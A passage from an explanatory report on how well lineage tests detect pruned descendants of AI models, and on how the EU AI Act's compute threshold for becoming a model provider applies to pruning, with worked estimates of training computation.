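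*Training Leaves Traces* (2026) compares seven such tests, and one of its two benchmarks includes pruned networks. That benchmark has 52 pairs of small networks, and 30 of the pairs are a parent and a true descendant. Six of the descendants had 30% of their weights pruned. Distilled students count as unrelated because they inherit no weights. Six lightly pruned networks with layers of 48 neurons are too few and too small to estimate an error rate for pruned language models.

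Other tests have low reported error rates, but mainly for models that developers changed in other ways. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) reports an area under the curve of 0.977 for models related to Llama 3, which means the test scores a randomly chosen descendant above a randomly chosen non-descendant 97.7% of the time. The method relies on the changes that fine-tuning makes.

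*modelDNA* (2026) describes a tool that has to detect at least 95% of descendants while wrongly flagging at most 1% of other models. The tool produced no false positives on a set of artificially generated models. The real models chosen for a second benchmark include fine-tuned, merged, enlarged and rounded ones, but no pruned ones. Even at a false-positive rate of 1%, an investigator who compared a suspect with 1,000 unrelated models would get about ten false matches.

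### Responsibility under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives the provider of a general-purpose model duties such as documenting how it trained the model. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself, as a rule of thumb, if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the company can neither find out nor estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for models in the Act's highest risk category. A company that passes the threshold for an ordinary general-purpose model has to document its modification, but not the whole model.

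The longest recovery run that Dhoka and colleagues gave their pruned Qwen model shows how high this threshold is. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token. The unpruned model has 1.54 billion weights and the run used 4.48 million tokens, so the computation was at most

$$6 \times 1.54 \times 10^{9} \times 4.48 \times 10^{6} \approx 4.1 \times 10^{16}$$

The threshold, a third of 10²³, is about 3.3 × 10²² operations, or some 800,000 times as much. Star Elastic's training was far larger, at 160 billion tokens with up to 3.6 billion active weights, but by the same formula it took at most 3.5 × 10²¹ operations, about a tenth of the threshold. NVIDIA is the provider anyway because it made both the parent and the nested model, but another company could have done the same work without becoming a provider. A sub-model half the size of its parent would reach the threshold if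 its recovery training used two-thirds as many tokens as the parent's original training.

Deleting weights without retraining uses no training computation. Rath and Maliakkal pruned Mistral-7B this way, with only 128 samples of calibration text, and nearly doubled its share of stereotyped answers. A company that did the same would stay below the threshold no matter how much the model's behaviour changed. The Act does, however, have separate rules for products built on a model.
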